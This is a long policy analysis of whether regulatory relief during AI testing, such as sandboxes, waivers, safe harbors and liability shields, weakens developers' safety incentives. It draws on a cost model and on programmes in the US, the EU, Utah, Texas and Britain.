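# Does regulatory forbearance during testing weaken developer incentives for AI safety?

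## What regulatory relief is and how it changes a developer's costs

Regulatory forbearance is a regulator's decision not to apply or enforce a rule, usually for a limited time. Bank regulators have practised it for decades, at great cost when they applied it to American savings and loan associations in the 1980s. Governments now offer something like it to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). A developer that wants to test a new system can ask for a temporary release from particular rules, from fines or, under some proposals, from lawsuits. Supporters usually argue that existing rules fit new products badly and that officials learn more by watching a trial than by forbidding one. But such relief may also make developers less careful.

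The SANDBOX Act (2025), a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in the U.S. Senate, would set up a federal programme of waivers for AI. In *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, the Senate Commerce Committee argued that the bill would let developers experiment "while still preserving accountability". The Consumer Federation of America (2026) wrote to the Senate's leaders in August to oppose an AI sandbox in another bill, the CLARITY Act, arguing that it would expose people's savings to untested technology "without existing legal safeguards". The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a safeguard. Consumers would keep their right to sue for actual damages under Cruz's bill, so its defenders can argue that lawsuits keep developers careful, while the Federation objects to losing the rules themselves.

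An intermediate view is that relief can improve safety if a firm keeps it only while it meets safety and reporting duties. There is little evidence to settle the matter. Many relief programmes are regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, reports that there is little empirical research on whether sandboxes work, and notes that commentators disagree about whether they should relax rules at all.

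### Five kinds of relief

"Relief" covers several legal instruments, which spare a developer different costs. A sandbox is a programme that may include one or more of these instruments, or none.

| Kind of relief | Who grants it | Whom it binds | Can injured people still sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver: a formal suspension or change of a rule for a named firm | The agency in charge of the rule, under a power from the legislature | The agency, while the firm keeps to the terms | Usually yes, though a claim that rests on the waived rule may need express protection |
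| Non-enforcement: officials leave a breach alone | Agency officials | Nobody | Yes |
| No-action letter: a statement that an agency or its staff does not intend to act against a described activity | The agency or its staff | At most the issuing agency, sometimes only one division's staff | Yes |
| Safe harbor: protection for anyone who meets stated conditions | Usually the legislature | The authorities or courts that the provision covers | It depends on the text: some safe harbors stop only fines, others stop lawsuits |
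| Liability shield: a law that blocks or caps claims for damages | The legislature | Courts, and so the people harmed | No, or only up to the cap |

Under the SANDBOX Act, the head of the agency concerned would decide on each application for a waiver, with an appeal to the director of the White House science office. A firm that kept to its written agreement would face no civil or criminal enforcement of the waived provision by the government, but consumers would keep any existing right to sue for their actual losses or seek a court order such as an injunction. In *A Proposed Framework for Enforcement Discretion Could Significantly Advance Deployment of AI*, the law firm Steptoe lists the survival of private claims among the bill's shortfalls, which suggests that developers would value the removal of those claims.

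No-action letters give firms limited protection. At the CFTC, the American derivatives regulator, a no-action letter binds only the staff of the division that wrote it, while an "exemptive letter", which is closer to a waiver, also binds the Commission. The CFPB, the consumer-finance regulator, wrote in its *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters* (2025) that a letter "cannot bind, and never could bind" states or private plaintiffs. Letters under that policy were to expire after two years, and the bureau could end them sooner if the product did not perform as the firm had described. Withdrawing a letter carries legal risk for an agency, however, because a federal appeals court held in July 2023 that the CFTC's withdrawal of a no-action letter was a final decision open to review in court, as Law360 reported in *5th Circ. Ruling Will Spur Challenges To No-Action Letters* (2023).

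Article 57(12) of the European Union's AI Act, in the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 57*, is a safe harbor of the narrow sort. Authorities may not fine a sandbox participant that observes its agreed plan and follows official guidance in good faith. The participant remains liable for damage to third parties. Martin Ebner, a lawyer whom Hodge (2026) interviewed for *AI and regulatory sandboxes*, warns companies that the protection "is not immunity from civil liability". Some critics think this puts developers off joining, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*

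A liability shield goes further than anything above because it takes away the injured person's claim. The AI Now Institute, in *Reject Federal Sandbox and Civil Immunity Bills*, classifies the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, as a liability shield. A safe harbor can also act as a shield if meeting its conditions gives the developer full immunity. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, warns against a bargain of this kind, in which a developer earns "blanket immunity" by certifying its product against a standard.

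### What counts as a test

Arguments about "relief during testing" often go wrong because the word covers three quite different activities.

In an internal evaluation, a developer's staff or contractors test a system before release. Few outsiders should be at risk as long as the system stays inside the test environment. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system reaches the market, though other laws still apply.

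The AI Act's term for a supervised trial is "testing in real-world conditions", which *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes as temporary testing outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior official approval. The exemption for development does not cover such trials.

In its loosest usage, "testing" means a temporary commercial offering. The SANDBOX Act would allow waivers so that firms can "test, experiment, or temporarily provide to consumers" their AI products. The firm would have to limit the offering and tell consumers about the risks. But a waiver would last two years and could be renewed four times, so a "test" might run for a decade and be hard for customers to tell from an ordinary launch.

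These differences affect the developer's incentives because they change who bears the loss. If a failed evaluation damages only the developer's own equipment, the developer already has reason to prevent it, and relief from public rules changes little. If the test involves thousands of paying customers, most of the loss may fall on other people.

### A small model of the developer's costs

Economists explain how much care a firm takes by what carelessness would cost it. In *liability for accidents*, Shavell (2008) writes *x* for spending on care, *p(x)* for the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* for the harm an accident does. The best level of care for society minimizes the expected total, *x + p(x)h*. An injurer who must always pay damages equal to *h* faces exactly that total, so the prospect of paying deters carelessness and leads the injurer to choose that level of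 care.

For an AI developer, *L* replaces *h* and stands for the total cost of an incident to the developer. It includes the developer's own losses (repairs, lost customers and a damaged reputation), the damages it pays and any fine. The developer then minimises *x + p(x)L*. Relief from a fine or from damages lowers *L* without changing the technology.

In this invented example, a developer can spend nothing, $1m or $3m on safeguards, which makes the chance of an incident 10%, 4% or 2% respectively. An incident costs the developer $10m in its own losses, $80m in damages and a $30m fine, so *L* is $120m when damages and fines both apply. The expected total cost of spending $3m is then $3m plus 2% of $120m, or $5.4m. The table gives the expected total for each level of spending under each regime, with the cheapest choice under each regime in bold.

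| Spending on safeguards | Chance of an incident | Everything in force (*L* = $120m) | Fine waived (*L* = $90m) | Fine waived and damages shielded (*L* = $10m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $12.0m | $9.0m | **$1.0m** |
| $1m | 4% | $5.8m | **$4.6m** | $1.4m |
| $3m | 2% | **$5.4m** | $4.8m | $3.2m |

The developer spends $3m with everything in force, $1m if the fine is waived, and nothing if it is also shielded from damages. The first million cuts the chance of an incident by six percentage points, so it is worth spending only if *L* is above about $17m. The next two million cut it by only two points, so they are worth spending only if *L* is above $100m. In this example, relief changes the developer's behaviour if it lowers *L* below one of those two thresholds. Otherwise it just saves the developer money.

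Less spending can be better for society. Suppose the $80m in damages exactly matches the harm to other people. An incident then costs society $90m, because the fine only moves money from the developer to the treasury. Society's totals are therefore the same as those in the "fine waived" column, and the lowest is at $1m of spending. With the fine in force, the developer was spending $2m more to prevent $1.8m of expected loss, so waiving the fine saves society $0.2m. The shield, however, raises society's expected cost from $4.6m to $9m.

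The shield also creates moral hazard, which means that someone takes more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. The developer saves $1m on safeguards, while the expected harm to others rises from $3.2m to $8m. Waiving a fine weakens deterrence, but it need not create moral hazard, because if damages already cover the harm, others bear none of the loss. I think people who object to waivers on grounds of moral hazard are assuming that damages fall short of the harm.

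Regulatory relief can be compared to liability insurance. Shavell points out that full liability cover does not weaken incentives when insurers can observe how careful a client is and charge careless clients more. When insurers cannot observe care, full cover could create severe moral hazard. A regulator that grants relief without checking a developer's safeguards is like an insurer that cannot observe care, while one that inspects the safeguards and can withdraw the relief is closer to an insurer that adjusts its premiums.

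The effect also depends on how much a developer trusts the relief. If it believes there is more than a one-in-three chance that it will have to pay the $30m fine anyway, its expected *L* stays above $100m and it keeps spending $3m. A regulator's decision not to enforce a rule may therefore change conduct less than a binding waiver of the same rule.

### When damages do not cover the harm

So far the example has assumed that victims always sue, that the developer can always pay, and that courts value the harm correctly. The case for waiving the fine depends on all three assumptions.

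Suppose the true harm to others is $200m but courts still award only $80m, perhaps because much of the harm is hard to prove. The developer's choices are the same as before, but an incident now costs society $210m, so spending $3m on safeguards is best for society. The fine led the developer to spend that amount, and waiving it raises society's expected cost from $7.2m to $9.4m.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) adds two such gaps to the formula. The injurer then minimises *x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*, where *q* is the chance that anyone sues and *y* is the injurer's assets. It counts the harm only up to what it owns, and only in proportion to the chance of a suit, so it takes too little care unless a suit is certain and its assets cover the harm. Shavell's examples of harms that may never reach court are environmental and health risks, where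 the damage is hard to trace or spread over many people. Some harms from AI look similar, such as a biased screening tool that slightly disadvantages each of many applicants.

If the harm is again $80m but the chance of a suit is 5%, expected damages per incident fall to $4m. With the fine in force, *L* is $44m and the developer spends $1m. With the fine waived, *L* is $14m and the developer spends nothing, even though victims have the same right to sue. Higher damages could in principle make up the difference. Shavell's rule is to divide the harm by the chance of liability, which here gives an award of $1.6bn. The SANDBOX Act's guarantee of "actual damages" would not cover an award that large.

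The other gap is the judgment-proof problem, which means that a firm that cannot pay for all the harm it might do is not fully deterred by having to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the idea to the most advanced AI and cites strong evidence of the effect from studies of environmental liability. In this example, a start-up that could lose at most $15m in total would spend nothing on safeguards, with or without the fine, because a fine after the event is one more bill that it cannot pay. A rule requiring $1m of safeguards before the test begins would change that, so waiving this kind of rule, unlike waiving the fine, would remove the only protection that worked.

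The result also depends on the liability rule. The example uses strict liability, under which the developer pays for any harm it causes. Under the more common negligence rule, it pays only if its care fell below the standard that courts expect. If that standard is $1m of spending, the developer spends $1m whether or not the fine applies, because that is enough to avoid damages. But courts often look to safety rules when they decide how much care was due, so a waiver might lower that standard too.

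The costs of an incident also do not always fall on the firm that could best prevent it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. The businesses bear the reputational damage and regulatory penalties, while the supplier gains from safety only through the fees it can charge. In this model, the supplier may invest less in safety than would be best for the market as a whole, because its fees do not capture the full value of its work. A minimum safety requirement raises investment. The model covers everyday errors such as bad advice or toxic output, but not catastrophes. Still, the result suggests that the $10m of "own losses" in the example may be too high for a developer that reaches the public through other firms.

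All of these models treat care as money spent on safeguards. But a developer running a test also decides how hard to look for faults and how much to write down. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes how, in cyber insurance, firms hide the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. A larger *L* makes safeguards more valuable, but it also makes a written record of failure riskier to keep, an effect the table leaves out.

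## The testing relief offered to AI developers

Most of the relief now offered to AI developers lowers the penalty for an incident but leaves them liable for damages. The programmes differ more in how a firm gets relief, what it must report and who can withdraw the relief. Two are bills that the US Congress has not passed. The European Union, Utah and Texas have enacted theirs, while the British scheme began as a government proposal in October 2025.

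| Programme | What it relaxes | Who decides | How long | What the firm reports | Private suits | How relief ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANDBOX Act (bill) | Named federal agency rules | The agency, then the White House science office on appeal | 2 years, renewable up to 10 | Harmful incidents within 72 hours, plus periodic reports | Consumers keep suits for actual damages and injunctions | Expiry, or revocation for an uncorrected breach |
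| CLARITY Act AI labs (bill, July 2026 text) | Named financial regulations | The firm's financial regulator | At least 1 year, no maximum | Whatever the regulator's terms require | Not barred | The agreed end date, a court injunction, or penalties that regulators would set |
| EU AI Act, Article 57 (law) | Fines only | A national authority | As the sandbox plan provides | As the plan provides | Liability to third parties stays | End of the plan, or suspension if nobody can reduce a serious risk |
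| Utah (law) | Penalties, by negotiated agreement | The state AI office and the agencies concerned | 12 months, extendable by 12 | As the agreement provides | Injured users are not parties to the agreement | Expiry or breach |
| Texas (law) | State licences and other waived rules | The state's technology department and the agency concerned | 36 months, extendable | Quarterly reports | The protection covers state enforcement | Expiry or removal |
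| UK AI Growth Lab (proposal) | Rules that block a trial | The government or a regulator | Limited, length not fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed | Breach of licence or an unacceptable risk |

### The SANDBOX Act, step by step

Under U.S. Senate bill S. 2750, a firm would first apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It would name each provision it wants waived or modified, list the foreseeable risks, explain how it would reduce them, and argue that the benefits outweigh the remaining risks. Acceptable benefits include helping consumers and creating jobs, but the benefit need not go to the public, since a firm may also seek to "enhance the operational efficiency of the business."

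The firm can ask for relief from agency rules but not from statutes. The bill defines rules broadly, to include guidance, bulletins and even published answers to frequently asked questions, and it covers rules that Congress ordered an agency to write. A letter from opponents on the website of the WGA, the screenwriters' union, overstates the bill's reach when it says the bill could arguably apply to "any law or regulation" that covers an AI company. The overstatement is perhaps small in practice, because many consumer, labour and environmental statutes are carried out mainly through agency rules.

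The review covers only three kinds of risk: risks to health and safety, unfair or deceptive trade practices, and "economic damage". The bill defines economic damage as likely "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer". On a literal reading, savings lost through a faulty AI adviser would not qualify, because the loss is not physical. The agency might still treat the loss as the result of an unfair practice, but it would have to argue the case.

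The science office then has 14 days to send the application to each agency whose rules the firm wants waived. The agency has 90 days to approve or refuse it and may ask for 30 more. If the agency misses the deadline, the office presumes that it has no objection and may go ahead. An agency that wants better safeguards can recommend them, which gives the firm 60 days to revise its application and the agency up to 60 days to review the revision. An agency that refuses outright has to explain how the waiver could cause one of the listed risks, how likely that is, and why it could not approve part of the request.

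If the firm appeals a refusal, the director of the science office has 60 days to decide whether the appeal "sufficiently addresses the concerns" in the agency's record. If it does, the director approves the waiver. The director can also propose waivers without a request from a firm, and any firm may apply to use one once it exists. If an agency refuses a waiver that the director proposed, the director prepares a reply to the agency's objections and then rules on that reply. An agency that knows the hazard well can therefore delay a waiver and record its objections, but it cannot stop one that the director wants.

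No waiver takes effect until the firm signs a written agreement with the director and the head of the agency. The agreement must set out how the firm will mitigate "any risk described in the record of the agency decision". If the agency let the deadline pass, there is no such record, and the bill requires the agreement to include little more than a list of the waived rules and a duty to report incidents. The agency head still has to sign, which may give the agency some leverage to ask for more.

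The firm must report an incident within 72 hours of when it happens, even if the firm hasn't noticed it by then. The duty covers harm to a consumer's health or safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive practices, but not near misses. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers during a test, the firm might not have to report that either, depending on how officials read "economic damage". The firm must also report to the director 40 days into the waiver, just after the halfway mark, and a month before the end. These reports describe adverse incidents, unforeseen risks and any redress given to consumers. The firm must keep its records and open them to the director on request, which partly addresses the worry that developers will avoid recording failures but cannot make them look for failures.

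Renewal is nearly automatic. The director must grant it unless circumstances have materially changed or the firm is breaking the agreement and cannot fix the breach. The agency that wrote the rule has no vote on renewal, and the firm does not have to show that the first two years went well.

Revoking a waiver is harder, because the bill allows it only if the firm breaches the agreement and fails to correct the breach within 30 days. Even then, the director may leave the waiver in place or allow more time. If a product proved dangerous while the firm complied with every term, the waiver could run for its full two years unless the agreement provided for that case. However, the firm is protected from enforcement only while it complies, so a breach can expose it to enforcement even if the waiver isn't revoked.

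The programme could also lead to permanent changes in the law. Each year the director would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal because firms had operated safely without them. A resolution to make those changes would get fast-track treatment, with two hours of debate in the House. The director would also have to explain why Congress should amend or repeal even those rules for which agencies had refused a waiver. The Center for American Progress, in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, calls the bill "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". The prospect of repeal makes a clean record during the test more valuable to a developer, since it could help remove the rule permanently.

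### Whether the SANDBOX Act protects developers from liability

Accounts of the bill conflict on whether it would exempt AI developers from the law. Cruz told a Senate hearing that a sandbox "is not a free pass" and that AI companies would still have to follow the same laws as everyone else, according to Insurance Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI 'Sandbox' to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025). Critics tend to describe such programmes as immunity. The bill treats developers' liability to the government very differently from their liability to injured people.

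Section 702(k) gives the firm immunity from government enforcement for breaking the waived rule, as long as the firm keeps to its agreement. Cruz's remark is therefore wrong about the waived rules, although it is correct about every other law.

The same section preserves injured consumers' existing right to sue, so the firm gets no immunity from their claims. The firm must also publish a notice that it is "not immune from existing civil liability for any loss or damage". In the worked example above, the SANDBOX Act moves a developer from the first column to the second, which removes the fine but leaves the $80m in damages.

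The guarantee expressly protects only consumers, not businesses or bystanders whom a test harms. It covers actual damages, but not punitive damages or the fixed sums that some statutes award. These limits may matter less than they seem, because the programme can waive only federal agency rules. All other law still applies, so a bystander's ordinary negligence claim under state law should survive without special protection. The claims most at risk are those that depend on a breach of the waived rule. The right to sue would remain, but a court would have to decide whether a firm can breach a rule that the government has waived.

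The U.S. Senate record shows no action on the bill since September 10, 2025, when Cruz introduced it and it was referred to the Commerce Committee. That need not reflect a lack of support, since Cruz chairs the committee and, as Kraus (2026) notes in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, steered through the only major AI bill that Congress had passed since ChatGPT appeared. But the bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

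### The AI labs in the CLARITY Act

The CLARITY Act is mainly a cryptocurrency bill. Its AI provisions were added late, on July 22, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026). Most of their wording comes from an earlier bill by Senator Mike Rounds, the U.S. Senate's *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025), whose stated aim is to let firms experiment "without expectation of enforcement actions".

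Section 10509 of the U.S. Senate's *Clarity Act* would require six financial regulators, including the Federal Reserve and the CFPB, to each set up an "AI Innovation Lab". Only firms that one of the six already regulates could apply, so the relief would go mostly to banks and other companies that use AI in financial products. AI developers would benefit mainly as suppliers to those companies. An applicant would name a regulation it wants waived or modified and propose another way to meet it, which the bill calls an alternative compliance strategy. If the regulator approved the strategy, it could enforce the regulation only as the strategy specified.

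No White House office could overrule the regulator under this bill, but the regulator would have limited freedom to refuse. It must approve an application that the firm shows is "more likely than not" to meet the bill's standards, such as serving the public interest and posing no systemic risk to the financial system. It has 120 days to decide and can take another 120. If it still hasn't decided, the application is deemed approved. If it refuses, it cannot take enforcement action over the proposed project until 30 days after it explains the refusal.

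The bill requires that a project be allowed to run for at least a year. It sets no maximum, a point Woodall (2026) stresses in *Sandbox or Quicksand*, a critical brief on the House and Senate versions. Woodall also argues that regulators would lack authority to impose the limits a risky project needs. But the Senate text lets a regulator attach "any additional limitations or conditions" to an approval. It doesn't require the regulator to do so, or to keep monitoring the project afterwards.

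Regulators would find it difficult to end a project early. They could ask a federal court to stop a project that presented "an immediate danger to consumers or investors", or a risk to financial markets, deposit insurance or national security. They would write their own rules for firms that break the terms of their projects, and would keep their power to act against fraud, market manipulation and unsafe or unsound practices. According to Woodall, the House version would let a regulator order a project to stop without going to court, but only if the project was already causing harm that nobody could mitigate or repair.

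The same Senate bill would also create a separate, more tightly controlled sandbox for innovative financial products, run jointly by the SEC, which regulates securities, and the CFTC. Firms could stay for two years, with one further year if they were making real progress towards leaving. They would have to post the details of their participation on a public website. If a firm broke the terms, the regulators could order it to stop, revoke its relief or tighten its conditions at any time, without seeking an injunction. The bill's provisions for AI labs include neither a time limit nor a similar power to end relief quickly.

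The AI section does not require incident reporting either, although a regulator could make it a condition. Regulators would send Congress annual reports on project outcomes but could not name the firms that took part. Customers and rival developers would therefore learn little about which tests had gone badly, and participants would have less reason to worry about their reputations.

Nothing in section 10509 bars private lawsuits, and a separate section of the bill keeps existing powers against fraud and deceptive practices. The U.S. Senate's *Section-by-Section Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* (2026) explains that this separate section covers private parties as well as regulators. Americans for Financial Reform (2026) and 77 other groups warned in a July letter that people harmed under the waivers would have "little to no path for redress". The warning is more persuasive for claims that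 depend on a waived regulation, because section 10509 lacks the SANDBOX Act's express promise that consumers can still sue for actual damages.

The bill came closer to passing than Cruz's has. An earlier text, without the AI labs, cleared the Senate Banking Committee by 15 votes to 9 in May 2026, according to Senator Cynthia Lummis's office in *Lummis Releases Updated Clarity Act Text* (2026). Republicans published a further revision of 630 pages on September 10, according to The Block's *Senate Republicans unveil revised crypto bill ahead of key Clarity Act vote* (2026). Five days later the Senate voted 49 to 50 against moving to take up the bill, and senators never voted on final passage, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Frames CLARITY Act Dispute Around Crypto Contract Terms* (2026). The bill was still pending in mid-November, when Daodu (2026) considered its chances before January in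 *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*.

### Programmes in Europe, Utah, Texas and Britain

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act waives less than either American bill. The developer's duties under the Act still apply during the test, and only the fines are waived. This protection can extend to fines under other laws, such as data protection law, if the authority responsible for that law actively helped supervise the sandbox. Authorities must ensure that participants deal with any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and they can suspend the testing if no effective remedy exists, even if the developer has followed its plan.

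European developers may have to wait for a place in a sandbox. The Act originally gave each member state until August 2, 2026 to have at least one sandbox running. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to move that deadline to August 2, 2027, in a package that also delayed several other parts of the Act.

Utah negotiates relief with individual firms. Under the state's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, a firm can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agencies concerned. The agreement may lower the firm's fines, give it time to correct a violation before any penalty, and settle when it must compensate users. These terms can preserve much of the deterrent, because a firm that faces a smaller fine, or a fine only if it fails to correct a violation in time, still risks a state penalty that a full waiver would remove.

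The best-known use of the Utah programme is a pilot that the state announced in January 2026. Doctronic, a health-technology company, would let an AI system renew certain prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot excluded controlled drugs. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system worked alone, and the company said it had bought malpractice insurance that covered the AI. The insurance affects the company's incentives as much as the review does, because it makes an injured patient more likely to be paid and gives an insurer a reason to examine how careful the company is.

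Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on January 1, 2026. Its sandbox lets a firm test an AI system for up to 36 months, or longer for good cause, without the state licences or other authorisations it would normally need. The attorney general and state agencies may not punish a participant for breaking a rule that the sandbox has waived. Some prohibitions still apply, including the Act's bans on AI systems built to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. Participants report every quarter on how the system performs, how they are reducing its risks and what users have told them. Officials can remove a firm from the sandbox if its system poses an undue risk to the public.

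Britain's proposed AI Growth Lab would let firms test AI products in real conditions while officials temporarily suspended or changed particular rules. In October 2025 the government opened a consultation on the plan, asking whether it should run the lab itself or leave each trial to a lead regulator. It proposed to license participants. If a firm broke its licence or an unacceptable risk appeared, officials would stop the test and could fine the firm. They could not relax protections for consumers, safety, workers' rights or fundamental rights. If the final version kept these exclusions, British developers would get more relief from rules about permission and procedure than from rules about harm.

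### Bills that shield developers from lawsuits

None of the programmes above takes away an injured person's ordinary claim for damages. Two other American bills would do so without requiring a test, and both would cover AI systems already on the market.

Lummis's RISE Act concerns AI that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use to serve clients. If the AI made an error, the client could still sue the professional but generally not the developer. To earn this protection, the developer would have to publish, and keep up to date, documents describing how the system was trained and tested, how it is meant to behave and where it is known to fail. A developer that acted recklessly or committed fraud would lose the protection. The bill does not set a level of safety that the system must reach, so a developer could publish an honest account of a poor system and remain protected, although its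 customers might then go elsewhere.

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, proposed in 2026, covers much larger harms. As introduced, it would protect developers of the most expensive AI models from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1bn of damage to property. To qualify, a developer would have to publish its safety protocol and a report on the model, and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The threat of a lawsuit is already weakest for harms this large, because damages could exceed what even a large company owns. The bill would remove what remains of that threat for developers that were negligent but not reckless. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

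## The case that relief during testing weakens safety incentives

Consumer, labour and civil rights groups have led the opposition to the American bills. In mostly short letters and statements, they focus more on harm to customers than on how developers would behave, but they also argue or assume that relief would make firms less careful. Economists who studied the savings and loan crisis made a similar case against forbearance for failing lenders and tried to measure its cost.

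### A smaller penalty for carelessness

A firm's expected penalty for carelessness is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A waiver removes one penalty, and in the cost model above that can be enough to make a developer spend less on safeguards. Public Citizen, a consumer group, said in its statement *SANDBOX Act Puts Public Safety on the Chopping Block* that Cruz's bill would give "hall passes" to the makers of unsafe AI products. Americans for Financial Reform and its allies described a moral hazard in the CLARITY Act's AI labs, in which financial firms would reap the rewards while customers and the economy "would bear the risks and harms".

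Relief can also lower the chance that officials catch a careless firm. Woodall points out that a firm applying to an AI lab could propose a compliance strategy that leaves out supervision. The regulator would keep its power to punish fraud but would have fewer chances to notice it. Waiving one rule might therefore weaken others that stay in force.

Cruz says in IAPP's *US senator aims to advance US AI leadership* that "Conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI", but Woodall says the CLARITY Act would let an AI system do things that are unlawful for a person. Each is right about part of the law. Contract and negligence law would apply as before, but a waived rule would no longer bind the firm with the waiver, while still binding a firm that did the same thing without AI.

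In June 2025 the NAACP and an environmental law group announced that they intended to sue xAI under the Clean Air Act for running gas turbines without a permit at its Memphis data centre. The American Prospect's *Ted Cruz Attempts to Exempt Big Tech From the Law* (2025) argues that under Cruz's bill, xAI could simply have asked for a waiver. That is doubtful, since the bill applies to agency rules but not statutes, and powering a data centre may not count as testing an AI product. Even so, the bill's guarantee of a right to sue would not have covered the people breathing the fumes, because they were neighbours rather than consumers.

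Reputation is a better reply than the fact that other laws still apply, because it works without a court. *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025) notes that Cruz's bill requires firms to report incidents under a public disclosure system. A well-known developer could therefore lose customers over a careless test. The threat is weaker for a little-known start-up or a supplier whose name the public never sees. It would also be weaker under the CLARITY Act, because regulators could not name participants in their reports to Congress.

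Public Citizen doubts that technology companies will restrain themselves. *From Principles to Policy* (Branch, 2025), the group's testimony to a House committee, cites social media as a warning. Social media companies insisted they needed Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from most claims over what users post, and then released products that harmed children and spread election misinformation. But Section 230 is a liability shield with no end date, so the comparison counts more against the RISE Act than against a waiver that leaves most lawsuits in place.

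### Why risky products may attract more applications

A waiver is worth most to the firm most likely to break the rule. Suppose two developers each face a $30m fine for an incident, and one has a 2% chance of an incident and the other 10%. Waiving the fine saves the first developer $0.6m on average and the second $3m. If an application costs $1m in lawyers and paperwork, only the second will apply.

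According to the coalition's letter on the CLARITY Act, financial firms already use AI within existing law for customer service, underwriting, trading and risk management. If most uses of AI can comply, the firms that ask for waivers may be disproportionately those whose systems cannot. Woodall goes further and argues that the bill "creates an incentive for firms to deploy risky AI systems" to obtain exemptions. On this view, relief both attracts risky products and leads firms to create them. Cruz's bill might have the same effect, since it covers any product that uses AI "in whole or in part". The American Prospect suggests that even a refrigerator with an AI feature could qualify.

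However, a safe product may break an outdated rule. Many transport regulations assume a human driver, a problem that the Foundation for American Innovation has raised, as Lawfare reports. The maker of a driverless lorry might therefore need a waiver even if the lorry was safe. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concedes that regulation has not significantly held back AI for ordinary consumers, but argues that it has in health care, transport and finance. If Cato is right, the need for a waiver is weak evidence of how dangerous a product is.

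The screening that supporters expect to keep out dangerous applicants may be weak. Under Cruz's bill, the firm writes the risk assessment itself, an arrangement criticized in the coalition letter on the WGA website, and it knows far more about the product than the agency does. The CLARITY Act requires less of applicants, who Woodall notes would not have to specify what data their AI systems use or how the systems weigh them. Under the bill's "more likely than not" test, an official who saw a 40% chance that a project would fail the standards would still have to approve it.

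The American Prospect warns that companies could also flood agencies with applications, so that any the agencies didn't get to would be approved by default. This seems less likely than the article implies, because Cruz's bill still requires the agency head to sign an agreement before any waiver takes effect. Agencies may also be more cautious than critics expect. Reason Foundation's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes federal regulatory sandbox to encourage AI innovation, development*, a sympathetic account, says it is unclear how willing they would be to consider waivers at all.

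### Temporary relief that firms expect to keep

By the end of a two-year waiver, a product may have thousands of customers, as well as employees and investors who depend on it. Bringing the rule back would then hurt people who have done nothing wrong. A developer that foresees this has less reason to prepare for the rule. It also has a reason to sign up customers quickly, since the waiver becomes harder to end as more people rely on the product.

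The Consumer Federation of America worries about firms that "designed themselves to exist only within the coddling perimeter" of a sandbox. It also expects the CLARITY Act to encourage firms to keep profits and staff numbers low to stay in the programme. That would happen only if the programme limited participants' size. Woodall finds no limit on project size or growth in the bill's AI labs, so the incentive there would be to grow.

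The letter on the WGA website calls Cruz's bill "a pathway to permanent industry carve-outs" and argues that no pilot project could need ten years. The Center for American Progress likewise calls the promotion of innovation a "guise" for deregulation. This objection is hard to dismiss because renewal would be nearly automatic and the science office would recommend rules for Congress to repeal. The programme would end after 12 years, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2750*, but by then some firms might have had a decade to gain customers who would lobby for an extension.

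Governments do sometimes end relief. The CFPB discontinued its sandbox and its no-action letter policy in 2022 under President Biden, then announced in early 2025, under President Trump, that it would take applications again, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025). A firm that has seen this happen cannot count on keeping its relief and has reason to prepare for the full rules. But closing a programme is easier than withdrawing relief from a firm with many customers. And the threat of losing relief encourages care only if careless firms are more likely to lose it, which they are not if relief depends on which party holds power.

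The better reply is that the firm will face full liability once the waiver ends. If customers are still using the product then, it must comply with the rule, and rebuilding a finished product often costs more than designing it to comply from the start. A developer that expects the waiver to end on schedule therefore has a reason to build in safeguards during the test. Much of the disagreement is about whether developers would expect that.

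### Pressure from less careful rivals

Relief for one developer may affect how others behave. *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* (Goodwin, 2025) compares waivers for single firms with older White House efforts to ease rules for whole industries, which gave large companies a reason to lobby together. Individual waivers might divide them if firms come to see a waiver as "a form of competitive advantage". A developer with a waiver can release its product sooner or charge less for it, and its rivals must respond or lose sales.

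Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, offer a parallel. Kane and Yu (1994), in *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Cost*, argue that regulators reduced the profit margins of surviving thrifts by delaying action on insolvent ones. This supports only part of the argument, because lower profits need not mean weaker safeguards. In the cost model, the cheapest level of care depends on what an incident would cost the developer itself, and a rival's lower price does not change that. Competition could still reduce care if safeguards delay a release, since a delay does more harm to the developer when a rival may release first. It could also reduce care by leaving the developer with less future profit to lose in an accident.

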